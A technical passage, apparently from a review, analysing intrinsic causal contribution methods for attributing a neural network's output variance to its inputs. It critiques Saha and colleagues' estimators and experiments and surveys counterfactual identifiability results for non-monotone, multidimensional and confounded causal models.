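$$\phi(\hat Y\mid U_I)=\sum_{T\subseteq I}S_T,\qquad \mathrm{ICC}(X_j\to\hat Y)=\sum_{T\ni j}\frac{S_T}{|T|}.$$

Each input keeps its own index and gets an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Here $X_1$ gets $1/6+1/12=1/4$ and $X_2$ gets $4/6+1/12=3/4$. Averaging over the two orders also gives $1/4$ for $X_1$, which explains $1/6$ when it comes first and $1-4/6=1/3$ when it comes second. The statistician Art Owen published the second equation as a theorem in 2014. When the inputs are independent, every order is a causal order, so the Shapley and order-based versions are equal.

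If the inputs depend on each other, conditioning on their values no longer divides up the output's variance. In the running example, under both models A and B, $X_1$ explains 90% of the variance and $X_2$ explains 98%, which adds up to 188%. The noise variables are independent, however, so one can apply the Sobol calculation to the function that turns noise into output. For model A, this function is $3u_1+u_2$, with indices of 0.9 and 0.1. Owen's theorem applies directly to this function, so the Shapley ICC is a sum of the noise variables' Sobol indices even when the inputs are dependent.

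### The sampling algorithm

Computing $\phi$ directly would require two nested averages, an inner one over the unknown noise and an outer one over the known noise. The Jansen estimator, which Saha and colleagues take from sensitivity analysis, needs only one. For a given set $I$ it works as follows:

1. Draw two independent batches of noise vectors, $M$ and $N$, from the flow's noise distribution.
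2. Build a third batch, $Q$, which takes the noise of the inputs in $I$ from $N$ and all other noise from $M$.
3. Pass all three batches through the flow to get inputs, and then through the network to get outputs.
4. Compute the variance $V$ of the outputs of $M$ and $N$.
5. Subtract half the mean squared difference between the outputs of $N$ and $Q$ from $V$, and divide the result by $V$.

In model A with $I=\{1\}$, suppose the first draw of $M$ is $(-1,2)$ and the first draw of $N$ is $(1,1)$. Then $Q$ is $(1,2)$. The flow turns $N$ into the input $(1,3)$, for which the network outputs 4, and $Q$ into the input $(1,4)$, for which it outputs 5. Half the squared difference between these outputs is 0.5.

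The outputs of $N$ and $Q$ share the noise in $I$ and are otherwise independent, so half their mean squared difference is the variance that remains given this noise. In the example, the outputs differ by the difference between two independent values of $U_2$. This difference has variance 2, so half the mean squared difference is 1. Subtracting 1 from the total variance of 10 leaves 9, so $\phi$ is 0.9, the correct value.

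To reduce the sampling error, Saha and colleagues replace purely random draws with Sobol sequences, whose points cover the space more evenly. These sequences have the same inventor as the Sobol indices but are otherwise unrelated to them. The Shapley ICC needs $\phi$ for every subset of the inputs, or 32 subsets for five inputs. One can reuse the batches $M$ and $N$ for all of them, so each subset needs only a new $Q$.

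*Causal Explanations in Deep Learning Systems* (Rathore, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the paper's authors, explains the same estimator with two slips that cancel. It defines $\phi$ as the explained share but subtracts in the wrong order, which would make every contribution negative. Its last step then computes the unexplained share, which makes the contributions positive again.

### An algorithm that mixes rows of data

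The paper's appendix gives a second algorithm that computes the order-based ICC without a flow. It follows the steps above but replaces the two batches of noise with two batches of rows from the dataset. Each row of $Q$ takes the *values* of the inputs in $I$ from one dataset row and the values of all other inputs from another.

This changes what the algorithm estimates. When it mixes noise variables, the flow recomputes every input from the mixture, which preserves the usual dependence between the inputs. Mixing the input values directly loses that dependence. For example, the algorithm can combine the rows $(1,3)$ and $(-1,0)$ into $(1,0)$, where $X_2$ still has the value it took when $X_1$ was $-1$.

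A calculation for the running example, which is not in the paper, shows the size of the error. Let $I=\{1\}$ in model A. The outputs of $N$ and $Q$ differ by the difference between two independent values of $X_2$, which has variance $2\cdot5=10$. Half of this is 5, so the algorithm returns

$$\hat\phi=\frac{10-5}{10}=0.5,$$

while the true share is 0.9. It then gives $X_2$ the other 0.5, although the true share is 0.1. The result does not improve with more data, because 0.5 is the value to which the estimate converges.

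The algorithm can even return a negative value, although a share of a variance cannot be negative. If the second assignment is $X_2:=-2X_1+U_2$, the network outputs $-X_1+U_2$, which has a variance of 2, and $X_1$ accounts for half of it. The rows of $Q$ still differ from those of $N$ by a term that averages 5, so the algorithm returns $(2-5)/2=-1.5$.

The algorithm relies on a correct lemma, which also gives a simple way to repair it. For a set of inputs that come first in a causal order, the explained variance is the variance of the mean output given their values, and one can estimate this mean by regression. In model A, regressing the output on $X_1$ gives a slope of 3 and fitted values with variance 9, so the explained share is 0.9. Saarela and Karvanen estimate the parts of their variance decomposition from such fitted conditional means.

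### Three networks and their assumed graphs

Saha and colleagues trained one three-layer feedforward network on each of three datasets. The first is artificial and uses the equations of Reddy and colleagues, in which an input $W$ affects the outcome only through $Z$ and $X$. On the second, Auto-MPG, the network predicts cars' fuel consumption from five features. On the third, COMPAS, the network uses the criminal records and demographic features of 6,172 defendants to classify whether each is likely to commit a violent crime.

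| Dataset | Training and test cases | Source of the causal graph | Network's performance | Flow's distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 700 and 300 | The equations that generated the data | Error 0.102 | 0.56 |
| Auto-MPG | 274 and 118 | Drawn by Reddy and colleagues | Error 0.110 | 0.96 |
| COMPAS | 4,937 and 1,235 | Adapted from work on causal fairness | F1 score 0.912 | 0.96 |

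The error is the root mean squared error, and the F1 score is the same measure as in the German Credit test. Only the first graph is known to be correct. For the other two datasets, the contributions are at best correct for a graph that the researchers consider plausible. Both datasets contain discrete features, such as the number of cylinders or whether a defendant reoffended. Like Javaloy and colleagues, Saha and colleagues add random noise between 0 and 1 to these features. Adding this noise selects one of several mechanisms that fit the data.

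They trained the flows by minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy instead of by maximum likelihood, citing doubts about the latter. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of a large family of functions over real and generated data. With a suitable family, it is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. The training method does not affect the theorem, which concerns only the fitted flow.

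### How closely the flows fit

The theorem covers flows that match the data exactly. The fitted flows do not, and the 1-Wasserstein distances in the table are the only evidence of how far off they are. This distance is the smallest average distance one must move the generated points to turn them into the real ones. If a flow made one input 0.5 too high in every sample and was otherwise perfect, the distance would be 0.5.

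These figures are hard to interpret. They depend on the units of the inputs, and the paper does not report how the inputs were scaled. Even a perfect flow would not reach 0, because two finite samples from the same distribution never coincide, and the gap between them grows with the number of variables. Comparing one half of the real data with the other would have given a reference value, but the paper does not include this comparison.

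The error in ICC depends heavily on which part of the distribution the flow gets wrong. Suppose a flow for model A learned a coefficient of 1.8 instead of 2. The output would be $2.8u_1+u_2$, and $X_1$ would get 89% instead of 90%. If the flow instead reproduced the distribution of each input perfectly but made the two independent, the output would have variance $1+5=6$, and $X_1$ would get 17%. This second flow ranks the inputs in the wrong order, yet its distance from the true distribution is at most about 1.02 when the absolute differences are summed over the two inputs. The inputs of the three networks have other scales, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a distance near 1 does not guarantee that a flow has captured the dependence between inputs.

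In the thesis, Rathore also fitted flows to 10,000 artificial cases, 10,000 cases from ASIA (a standard simulated model of lung disease with seven binary inputs) and the 1,000 applicants in German Credit. The distances were 0.14, 0.54 and 0.38, respectively. Rathore also measured the distance for each input alone. On ASIA, these seven distances add up to 0.28, about half the joint distance of 0.54. The rest must come from the dependence between inputs or from the finite samples. That dependence is what separates an ICC from an ordinary variance share, so a misfit there is more worrying than one in the individual inputs.

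No result yet bounds the error in the ICC when the flow fits imperfectly. In practice, the fit could be checked by training several flows on the same data and comparing the resulting contributions. Under the theorem, exact fits give the same contributions, so large differences would show that the fits are not good enough. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the fits are good enough, because flows of the same design may all have the same error.

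### The perturbation score

Nobody knows the true contributions for a trained network on real data, so Saha and colleagues instead compared how well each method ranks the inputs. For every $k$, they kept the $k$ highest-ranked inputs, set the others to zero and recorded how much the network's output changed. A smaller total change counts as better, because a good ranking puts the inputs that matter first.

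The rivals include SHAP, integrated gradients and two relatives of the latter: gradient times input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an instance. LIME fits a simple model to the network around one instance. All five explain single predictions, so a further method groups their results into one ranking for the whole dataset. SP-LIME instead picks a few representative LIME explanations, and permutation importance shuffles one input at a time and measures the loss in accuracy. The totals, in units of 0.1, were:

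| Method | Artificial | Auto-MPG | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-based ICC | 1.90 | 2.52 | 5.18 |
| Shapley ICC | 1.90 | 2.52 | 5.17 |
| LIME | 1.90 | 2.72 | 6.06 |
| Permutation importance | 1.90 | 2.76 | 5.48 |
| SHAP | 1.90 | 2.78 | 8.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.90 | 2.84 | 5.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.90 | 2.86 | 6.47 |
| Gradient times input | 1.90 | 3.00 | 18.29 |
| SP-LIME | 4.77 | 6.48 | 6.36 |

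ICC did best on the two real datasets, beating its closest rival by 0.02 on Auto-MPG and 0.03 on COMPAS in the network's own units. It tied with six other methods on the artificial dataset. The paper reports no spread between runs for these totals. The abstract in the conference proceedings concludes that ICC gives "more intuitive and faithful explanations" than existing global methods.

The score does not depend on the causal graph, so it cannot support a causal reading of that conclusion. Setting an input to zero, the kind of overwriting on which Chattopadhyay and colleagues based the ACE, does not involve any arrow between inputs.

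In the running example, if a ranking puts $X_1$ first, one sets $X_2$ to zero, and the output of the adding network changes by 1.78 on average. If it puts $X_2$ first, one sets $X_1$ to zero, and the output changes by 0.80. A ranking that puts $X_2$ first therefore always scores better, simply because $X_2$ varies more. The ICC ranks $X_2$ first in model B, but in model A it ranks $X_1$ first, with 90% of the variance, and gets the worse score. An analyst who used the score to choose between the two attributions would choose model B's for any data with this distribution, even if model A had generated them.

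The score also doesn't reflect the sizes of the contributions, so 98% and 2% get the same total as 51% and 49%. This probably explains the tie on the artificial data, which has only three inputs to rank.

The tests in the thesis gave more mixed results. Rathore added noise to the inputs instead of setting them to zero, and also measured the change from perturbing the *highest*-ranked inputs, where a larger change is better. ICC did best on both measures on the artificial data. On ASIA, the order-based ICC was best on one measure and permutation importance on the other. On German Credit, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad beat both versions of ICC on both measures. Perturbing the low-ranked inputs changed the output by 0.079 for the two gradient methods and by 0.096 for ICC. This result doesn't count against ICC, just as the earlier wins didn't count in its favour, because both measures test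 how the network uses the numbers it receives.

On COMPAS, the order-based version of ICC ranked recidivism first and the Shapley version ranked it second, while most other methods gave it little weight and favoured the number of prior offences. To investigate, Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on one feature at a time. The F1 scores were 0.897 for age, 0.896 for recidivism and 0.891 for prior offences. These differences are too small to settle the ranking. Even large differences would not settle it, because a feature can predict well using information inherited from its causes, and ICC credits that information to the causes.

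### The missing contribution of W

The artificial data offer a better test, because the equations are known:

$$Z:=W/2+\varepsilon_Z,\quad X:=-W-Z+\varepsilon_X,\quad Y:=X^3+\log(Z^2)+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $W$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Saha and colleagues report that both versions of ICC gave $W$ a negligible score. They regard this as the expected result, since the outcome depends on $W$ only through $X$ and $Z$. The thesis reasons in the same way about its own artificial data, where an input with a limited direct effect received a low score.

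But ICC also counts influence that passes through other inputs. In the train example, train A affects train C only through train B, yet A accounts for about 92% of the variance of C's delay. An input with a small direct effect can therefore be expected to get a small score from integrated gradients or the ACE, but not necessarily from ICC.

What ICC should give $W$ depends on how strongly $W$ drives the other two inputs. Substituting $Z$ into the equation for $X$ gives

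$$X=-1.5\,W-\varepsilon_Z+\varepsilon_X .$$

Reddy and colleagues write the noise as $\mathcal N(0,0.1)$, where 0.1 could be the standard deviation or the variance. The variance of $1.5W$ is $2.25/12\approx0.19$. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the two noise terms add 0.02 to the variance of $X$, and $W$ accounts for 90% of the total. If 0.1 is the variance, they add 0.2, and $W$ accounts for 48%.

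One can carry the calculation through to the output by numerical integration, for a network that has learned $X^3+\log(Z^2)$ perfectly. The paper contains no such calculation. There is only one causal order, $W$, $Z$, $X$, and the order-based contributions are approximately:

| Meaning of 0.1 | $W$ | $Z$ | $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 26% | 71% | 4% |
| Variance | 8% | 61% | 31% |

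The network's reported error of 0.10 fits the first reading, because noise with a variance of 0.1 would keep the error above 0.31 unless Saha and colleagues rescaled the outcome. On the first reading, $W$ should get about a quarter of the variance and rank above $X$. The Shapley ICC of $W$ cannot be smaller than this, because the formula with Sobol indices includes both the full index of $W$'s own noise and a share of each interaction. The full index equals the order-based value for the first input in the order.

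Two faults could produce a score near 0. The first is in the appendix algorithm, which always returns exactly 0 for an input that the network does not use directly. If the network ignores $W$, then replacing $W$ in a row changes nothing, so the outputs of $N$ and $Q$ come from two unrelated rows, and half their mean squared difference equals the whole variance. This fault could explain the order-based score, although the paper describes fitting a flow for every dataset. It could not explain the Shapley score, which requires the flow. The second possible fault is a flow that had lost most of the dependence of $Z$ and $X$ on $W$. This would make both scores too small, and a distance of 0.56 does not rule it out. The trained network may also differ from the true function, especially where $Z$ is close to 0 and the logarithm falls steeply.

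The perturbation score would not have exposed the error. If the network ignores $W$, setting $W$ to zero does not change the output, so rankings that put $W$ last score better. On the first reading of the noise, the correct order is $Z$, $W$, $X$. With $k=2$, scoring this order involves setting $X$ to zero, which changes the output, while scoring $Z$, $X$, $W$ involves setting only $W$ to zero, which does not. The correct intrinsic contributions would therefore have scored worse than a ranking that attributes nothing to $W$.

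## Attributions when a mechanism is not monotone in its noise

By the theorem of Saha and colleagues, all flows that fit the data in the right causal order give each input the same Shapley ICC. This common value is the true one only if the real mechanisms are smooth and invertible, as the theorem assumes. For a counterexample, let $X_1$ and $U_2$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, let

$$X_2:=\mathrm{sign}(X_1)\,U_2,$$

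and let the network output $x_2$. Because the noise is symmetric, $X_2$ is standard Gaussian whatever the value of $X_1$. The data look exactly like two unrelated inputs.

Neither noise variable alone explains any of the output's variance. Someone who knows only that $U_2=1.5$ expects 1.5 or $-1.5$ with equal probability, which averages 0. Someone who knows only $X_1$ also expects 0. Together the two values determine the output, so each input has a Shapley ICC of 50%. A monotone flow fits the same data with $X_2:=V_2$ and gives $X_2$ everything:

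| Model | Shapley ICC of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Order-based ICC of $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 50% and 50% | 0% and 100% |
| Monotone flow | 0% and 100% | 0% and 100% |

Like the XOR example, this case leaves the order-based ICC unaffected.

For any fixed $X_1$ other than 0, the mechanism is smooth and invertible in its noise. It breaks the assumption that a mechanism changes continuously with the causes, because its direction jumps at $X_1=0$. A mechanism can also reverse without a jump if it stops being invertible somewhere. For example, $X_2:=X_1U_2$ reverses direction at $X_1=0$, where the noise has no effect. The true split is again 50% and 50%, while a monotone flow gives 18% and 82%.

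The size of the error depends on how often the direction reverses. If it reverses in a share $p$ of cases, the true Shapley ICC of $X_1$ in the opening example is $2p(1-p)$, which is 9.5% for $p=0.05$. In the version of model A with the flipping sign, the adding network outputs $3U_1+\mathrm{sign}(U_1)\,U_2$. The true Shapley ICCs for $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 95% and 5%, but a monotone flow gives 90% and 10%.

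### When two models agree on counterfactuals

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study mechanisms that are invertible in their noise for every value of the causes, which they call bijective. This class includes additive noise models and location-scale models, but also the sign-flip mechanism.

They prove that two bijective mechanisms $f$ and $\hat f$ give the same counterfactuals exactly when a single invertible function $g$ translates the noise of one into the noise of the other for all values $x$ of the causes:

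$$f^{-1}(x,v)=g\big(\hat f^{-1}(x,v)\big).$$

If the translation depended on $x$, as it does in the sign-flip example, a counterfactual would recover the noise with one translation and use it with another. When $X_2=2$, the true model recovers the noise value 2 if $X_1=1$ and $-2$ if $X_1=-1$, while the monotone model recovers 2 in both cases. For the instance $(1,2)$, the counterfactual output with $X_1=-1$ is therefore $-2$ in the true model and 2 in the monotone model.

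If such a translation exists for every input, the two models also give the same Shapley ICC, by the argument of Saha and colleagues. Fixing all counterfactuals is therefore sufficient to fix the Shapley ICC, but it isn't necessary. For example, suppose the direction reverses for $X_1<1$ in one model and for $X_1<-1$ in another. Both give $X_1$ a Shapley ICC of about 27%, but in many cases they give different counterfactual values of $X_2$.

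### Conditions for three kinds of graph

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give conditions under which the data determine a bijective mechanism up to such a translation. They depend on how the noise of the variable relates to its causes:

- **No hidden common causes.** The noise is independent of the causes. The variable must be a single number, and its mechanism must rise with the noise for all values of the causes or fall for all of them.
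- **An instrument.** The noise may be related to the cause, but an observed variable influences the cause, is independent of the noise and has no other effect on the outcome. The cause and the instrument take the same finite number of values, and the instrument must influence the cause strongly. The mechanism must again be monotone and also twice differentiable.
- **A backdoor variable.** An observed variable $Z$ accounts for all dependence between the cause and the noise. It must shift the distribution of the noise in sufficiently varied ways. The mechanism need not be monotone, and the outcome can be a vector.

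The published condition for the first graph requires only that, for each value of the causes, the mechanism either rise or fall with the noise. The sign-flip mechanism meets this condition, but the direction must be the same for all values, as the paper's counterexample shows. With $U$ uniform between 0 and 1, one mechanism returns $U$ if $X=1$ and $U-1$ if $X=0$. Another returns $U$ if $X=1$ and $-U$ if $X=0$. Both fit the same data, but for a case with $X=0$ and outcome $-0.3$, had $X$ been 1, the outcome would have been 0.7 under the first mechanism and 0.3 under the second.

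A backdoor variable can make monotonicity unnecessary by shifting the noise in a way that we can detect from the data. Suppose that $U_2$ has mean $Z$ in the sign-flip example. When $Z=1$, the mean of $X_2$ is 1 if $X_1$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, so we can detect the sign flip. We could not detect it if $Z$ changed only the spread of $U_2$.

Even the visible reversal has a second explanation. The mechanism $X_2:=\mathrm{sign}(X_1)\,Z+W$, with standard Gaussian noise $W$, fits the same data, but changing the sign of $X_1$ reverses only the part of $X_2$ that comes from $Z$. The theorem excludes this mechanism by assuming that $Z$ affects the outcome only through the noise and the cause. An analyst who uses the theorem therefore replaces an assumption about direction with one about how $Z$ acts.

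### Exogenous isomorphism

An attribution usually depends on several mechanisms at once. Chen and Du extend the idea of a common translation to whole models and call it exogenous isomorphism. Two SCMs are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and each noise variable $U_i$ of one has an invertible function $h_i$ such that:

- applying all the functions $h_i$ turns the noise distribution of the first model into that of the second;
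- matching noise values always produce the same outcome, so that $f_i^{(2)}(v,h_i(u_i))=f_i^{(1)}(v,u_i)$ for all values $v$ of the causes and almost all noise values $u_i$.

Their theorem states that exogenously isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual. The proof goes through the variables in causal order. If the earlier variables have the same values in both models after an intervention, matching noise gives the next variable the same value. Unlike an older notion of counterfactual equivalence, exogenous isomorphism does not require the analyst to know the real noise distribution.

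Chen and Du give an exact test for whether two bijective models with the same order and the same data distribution are isomorphic. The test converts a noise value in the first model to the outcome it produces, and then to the noise value that produces the same outcome in the second model. The models are isomorphic if and only if this conversion is the same for all values of the causes. In the sign-flip example, a noise value of 2 converts to 2 when $X_1=1$ and to $-2$ when $X_1=-1$, so the models are not isomorphic.

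The test compares two known models, but an analyst usually has one fitted model and does not know the true one. Chen and Du therefore consider the map from a variable's actual value to its counterfactual value when its causes change. If this map is known for every change, the model is identifiable up to isomorphism. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice. If the mechanism is monotone in its noise, the map can be found without further knowledge, because a counterfactual value keeps the rank of the actual one.

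### Triangular models without a common direction

Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, try to drop the common direction. They have robots in mind, where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on the contact. They keep the causal order and require each mechanism to be invertible for fixed causes. In place of monotonicity, they require that for every other model with the same order and the same data distribution, there is one function $\psi_i$ such that

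$$\big(f_i'(v,\cdot)\big)^{-1}\circ f_i(v,\cdot)=\psi_i\qquad\text{for all } v .$$

Chen and Du use this conversion to compare two models, but the condition here applies it to a model and all alternatives that fit the same data. Tan and colleagues' theorem about pairs of models is correct, but this condition is too strong to define a useful class. Both the sign-flip model and the monotone model fail it, because they fit the same data and no single $\psi_i$ connects them.

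One can construct such a rival for any model with continuous noise and at least two variables by reversing the ranks of a later variable's noise over part of an earlier variable's range. So no model of this kind meets the condition unless another assumption limits the rivals. One such assumption is global monotonicity. Another is that one knows where the mechanism changes direction, because one can then fit a flow that rises and falls in the same places.

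Tan and colleagues instead let their model learn the direction from data. The model combines a monotone flow with a gate that multiplies the flow's result by 1 or $-1$, depending on the causes. The gate cannot be learned from the likelihood, because a flexible flow fits each conditional distribution equally well in either direction. Training also uses a penalty that favours counterfactual maps with a constant slope. This penalty can help if the noise is skewed, because a true reversal has slope $-1$ everywhere, while the increasing map from a skewed distribution to its mirror image cannot have a constant slope. For symmetric noise, both maps have a constant slope, so the penalty cannot distinguish them.

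In simulations where the direction changed at a threshold, the mean squared error of the counterfactuals was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model. The gate's direction was correct about 98% of the time. Two of the four noise distributions, Gaussian and Student's t, are symmetric, so this accuracy suggests that the form of the fitted model supplied information about direction that is not in the data distribution.

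The improvement was small when reversals were rare. With about 15% of cases reversed, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and with about 49% reversed it fell from 1.05 to 0.21.

They also simulated a robot opening a door. Over three runs, their model was right about whether the door would have opened in 96% of counterfactual cases, compared with 71% for a conditional flow and 55% for a Transformer, though the flow predicted the door's angle more accurately. In a pushing task with fewer reversals, a linear model was right about whether the push would have succeeded in 75% of cases, and theirs in 56%. For these physical tests, Tan and colleagues used linear regressions in coordinates aligned with the contact, so knowledge of the geometry probably helped to determine the direction.

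One of their examples falls outside their class because its mechanism is not invertible. Hidden noise determines whether a contact sticks or slips, and a second noise variable then moves the object forwards or backwards. The object's movement shows whether the contact stuck, but not the exact value of the hidden noise.

### Two noise variables for one outcome

With two noise variables, an influence can stay hidden even if the mechanism is smooth and never jumps. Let $X$ be an angle, uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and let

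$$Y:=\cos(X)\,N_1+\sin(X)\,N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. For every $X$, the variance of $Y$ is $\cos^2(X)+\sin^2(X)=1$, so $Y$ is standard Gaussian and independent of $X$.

Suppose a network takes $X$ and $Y$ as inputs and outputs $y$. $X$ alone explains none of the output's variance. $N_1$ and $N_2$ together also explain none, because the sine and cosine average 0 over a full turn. All three variables together determine the output, so $X$ and $Y$ each have a Shapley ICC of 50% when the pair $(N_1,N_2)$ is counted as the noise of $Y$. A flow with one noise variable for $Y$ gives $X$ a Shapley ICC of 0%.

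The flow's counterfactuals are also wrong. Observing $X=0$ and $Y=1$ implies $N_1=1$ but leaves $N_2$ unknown. If $X had been $\pi$, $Y$ would have been $-1$, and if $X$ had been $\pi/2$, $Y$ would have equalled $N_2$. The flow predicts $Y=1$ in both cases.

If we also record a second outcome, $Y':=-\sin(X)\,N_1+\cos(X)\,N_2$, the mechanism becomes invertible, because $(Y,Y')$ is $(N_1,N_2)$ rotated by the angle $X$. But the pair is still independent of $X$, and a network that outputs $y$ still has the same true attributions. In two dimensions, unlike in one, a smooth mechanism can reverse the signs of both coordinates by rotating them gradually through a half-turn, and remain invertible at every angle.

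Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) generalize this idea in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. They take any mechanism with two-dimensional Gaussian noise, divide the values of the causes into two sets, and rotate the noise for one of the sets. The data distribution stays the same, but counterfactuals that move from one set to the other change, unless the mechanism gives the same result for every rotation of its noise. Such a mechanism needs only one noise variable.

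### Images and other vectors

An image has thousands of pixels, so modeling how disease or age affects it raises the rotation problem in many dimensions. The triangular models of Chen and Du allow vectors if the analyst orders their components. This rules out rotations, but the counterfactuals depend on the order, and pixels have no natural order.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, propose a condition that does not need an order. For each value of the causes, many maps turn the noise distribution into the distribution of images. They choose the one that moves the points by the smallest mean squared distance, called the optimal transport map. Under mild conditions this map is unique. It excludes the rotation, because rotating a round Gaussian cloud moves its points but leaves the cloud unchanged, and leaving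 each point in place gives the same cloud with zero distance moved.

They present this as monotonicity for vectors. A mechanism is monotone in their sense if

$$\langle f(\mathrm{pa},u)-f(\mathrm{pa},u'),\;u-u'\rangle\ge 0$$

for all noise values $u$ and $u'$, which means that the outcome never moves against the change in the noise. This condition alone is not enough. A rotation by 45 degrees satisfies it, since each change in the outcome is at most 45 degrees away from the change in the noise. The stronger assumption that nature uses the optimal transport map is what identifies the counterfactual.

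The counterfactual also depends on the assumed noise distribution, unlike in one dimension. Suppose that a two-dimensional Gaussian outcome has variances 4 and 1 and no covariance under one value of the cause, and variances 2.5 and 2.5 with covariance 1.5 under another. With standard Gaussian noise, the outcome $(2,0)$ under the first value becomes $(1.5,\,0.5)$ under the second. If the noise instead has the first of the two outcome distributions, the counterfactual is about $(1.55,\,0.66)$. An invertible map connects any two noise distributions, but this example shows that it need not preserve the counterfactuals. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues rely on the existence of such a map when they fix the noise as uniform and treat the choice as arbitrary.

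They tested the method on points of ellipses, a task from Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. The noise consists of the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is the point at that angle. Given one point, the model has to generate the whole ellipse. The flow of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had a mean error of 1% with a backdoor variable, but 607% when the angle was randomized and there was no such variable. In the randomized setting, the optimal transport flow had an error of 0.76%, and an ordinary continuous flow had 2.3%.

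These low errors are hard to attribute to the theorem. In the usual formula $(a\cos\theta,\,b\sin\theta)$, a longer half-axis $a$ lowers the first coordinate once $\theta$ passes 90 degrees, so the true mechanism is not an optimal transport map at those angles.

Chest X-rays have no known counterfactuals, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether a classifier detected the intended change. When they changed a patient's race in the model, the classifier's score for race differed from its score on real images by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for an earlier model. They state that such checks do not show that the counterfactuals are identified. A model could pass them by producing a convincing X-ray of a different patient.

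### Testing monotonicity or arguing for it

Neither observational data nor experiments that set the inputs can refute monotonicity, as the flipping version of model A showed. Refuting it would require observing the same case twice with the same noise, for example by measuring a patient under two treatments. In the opening example, the values of $X_2$ at $X_1=1$ and $X_1=-1$ would be mirror images, which would reveal the reversal. But the noise may change between measurements, and we cannot observe whether it did.

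Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to check how much the assumptions leave counterfactuals undetermined. They train one model on the data, then train a second to fit equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first model's. In an identifiable one-dimensional case, the fit worsened as soon as the counterfactuals differed. In a case with two-dimensional noise, the counterfactuals could differ by about as much as the interventions changed the outcome, with little loss of fit.

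One could train the second model in the same way to give a different Shapley ICC from the first. But this check cannot test assumptions that both models share, so two monotone flows would give the same wrong result on the sign-flip data.

Justifying monotonicity therefore requires knowing what the noise is. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues argue for it in video streaming, where the outcome is download speed, the cause is the chosen video quality, and the noise is the capacity of the network link. More capacity raises the speed at every quality. In simulations with known counterfactuals, their flows' squared errors were 4% to 10% of a standard simulator's.

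The direction in which a patient's traits affect the outcome could easily depend on the drug dose. A patient who breaks the drug down quickly may recover more slowly at a normal dose but be safer at an excessive one. If the noise stands for all unrecorded factors, it may combine traits like this with others that act in the same direction at every dose.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare monotonicity to the assumption in epidemiology that exposure to a risk factor never prevents the disease, and say that whether monotonicity is suitable depends on the context. The epidemiological assumption is about the effect of the cause, not of the noise, but it has a similarly strong influence on attributions. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) proves that, for binary variables, this assumption selects the highest counterfactual probability that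 the data allow. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% without it. Of those who recovered with it, between 17% and 83% would have recovered anyway. Assuming that the treatment never prevents recovery puts the figure at 83%, which gives the treatment the least possible credit.

An analyst who cannot defend monotonicity can still limit the Shapley ICC. With two inputs, an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and no hidden common causes, the data determine the share $\phi_1$ of the output's variance that $X_1$ explains when it comes first. The noise of $X_2$ alone explains between 0 and $1-\phi_1$, so $X_1$ adds between $\phi_1$ and 1 when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives

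$$\phi_1\;\le\;\mathrm{ICC}^{\mathrm{Shapley}}(X_1\to\hat Y)\;\le\;\frac{1+\phi_1}{2}.$$

In the opening example, this allows anything from 0% to 50%. For the adding network, it allows 90% to 95% with the arrow of model A, and it puts $X_2$ between 98% and 99% with the arrow of model B. A wrong arrow would therefore cause a far larger error in the adding network's attributions than a wrong assumption about monotonicity.

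## Attributions when inputs share hidden causes

The bounds on the adding network's attributions assume that no hidden variable affects both inputs. Without this assumption, even an analyst who knows the direction of the arrow cannot compute the effect of $X_1$. Let

$$X_1:=U_1,\qquad X_2:=b\,X_1+U_2,$$

where a hidden common cause may make the noise variables correlated. Pick any number $b$. Give $U_1$ a variance of 1, $U_2$ a variance of $1+(2-b)^2$, and the two a covariance of $2-b$. The inputs then have covariance $b+(2-b)=2$, and $X_2$ has variance

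$$b^2+2b(2-b)+1+(2-b)^2=5 .$$

Every value of $b$ therefore reproduces the Gaussian data of the running example exactly. Raising $X_1$ by 1 raises the mean output by $1+b$, which can be any number:

| Strength $b$ of the arrow | Correlation of the noise | Effect of raising $X_1$ by 1 | Do-Shapley values at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 0 (model C) | 0.89 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
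| 2 (model A) | 0 | 3 | 2 and 0 |
| 5 | $-0.95$ | 6 | 3.5 and $-1.5$ |

The effect of $X_2$ is still identifiable. Raising $X_2$ by 1 raises the mean output by 1 for every $b$, because no arrow runs from $X_2$ to $X_1$.

### Intrinsic contributions with dependent noise

The ICC attributes to each input the uncertainty that comes from its own noise. If a hidden cause affects both inputs, learning the noise of one also gives information about the noise of the other. Suppose a network receives both inputs of model C but outputs only $x_1$. Learning the noise of $X_2$ removes 80% of the output's variance, because it reveals much about the hidden cause. The Shapley formula then attributes 40% of the variance to $X_2$, although the network's output does not depend on $X_2$ and $X_2$ does not cause $X_1$.

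The experiment that gives the ICC its causal meaning also fails. A structure-preserving intervention should leave the joint distribution of the inputs unchanged, but in model C, drawing the noise of $X_2$ at random breaks the correlation between the inputs and reduces the variance of the adding network's output from 10 to 6.

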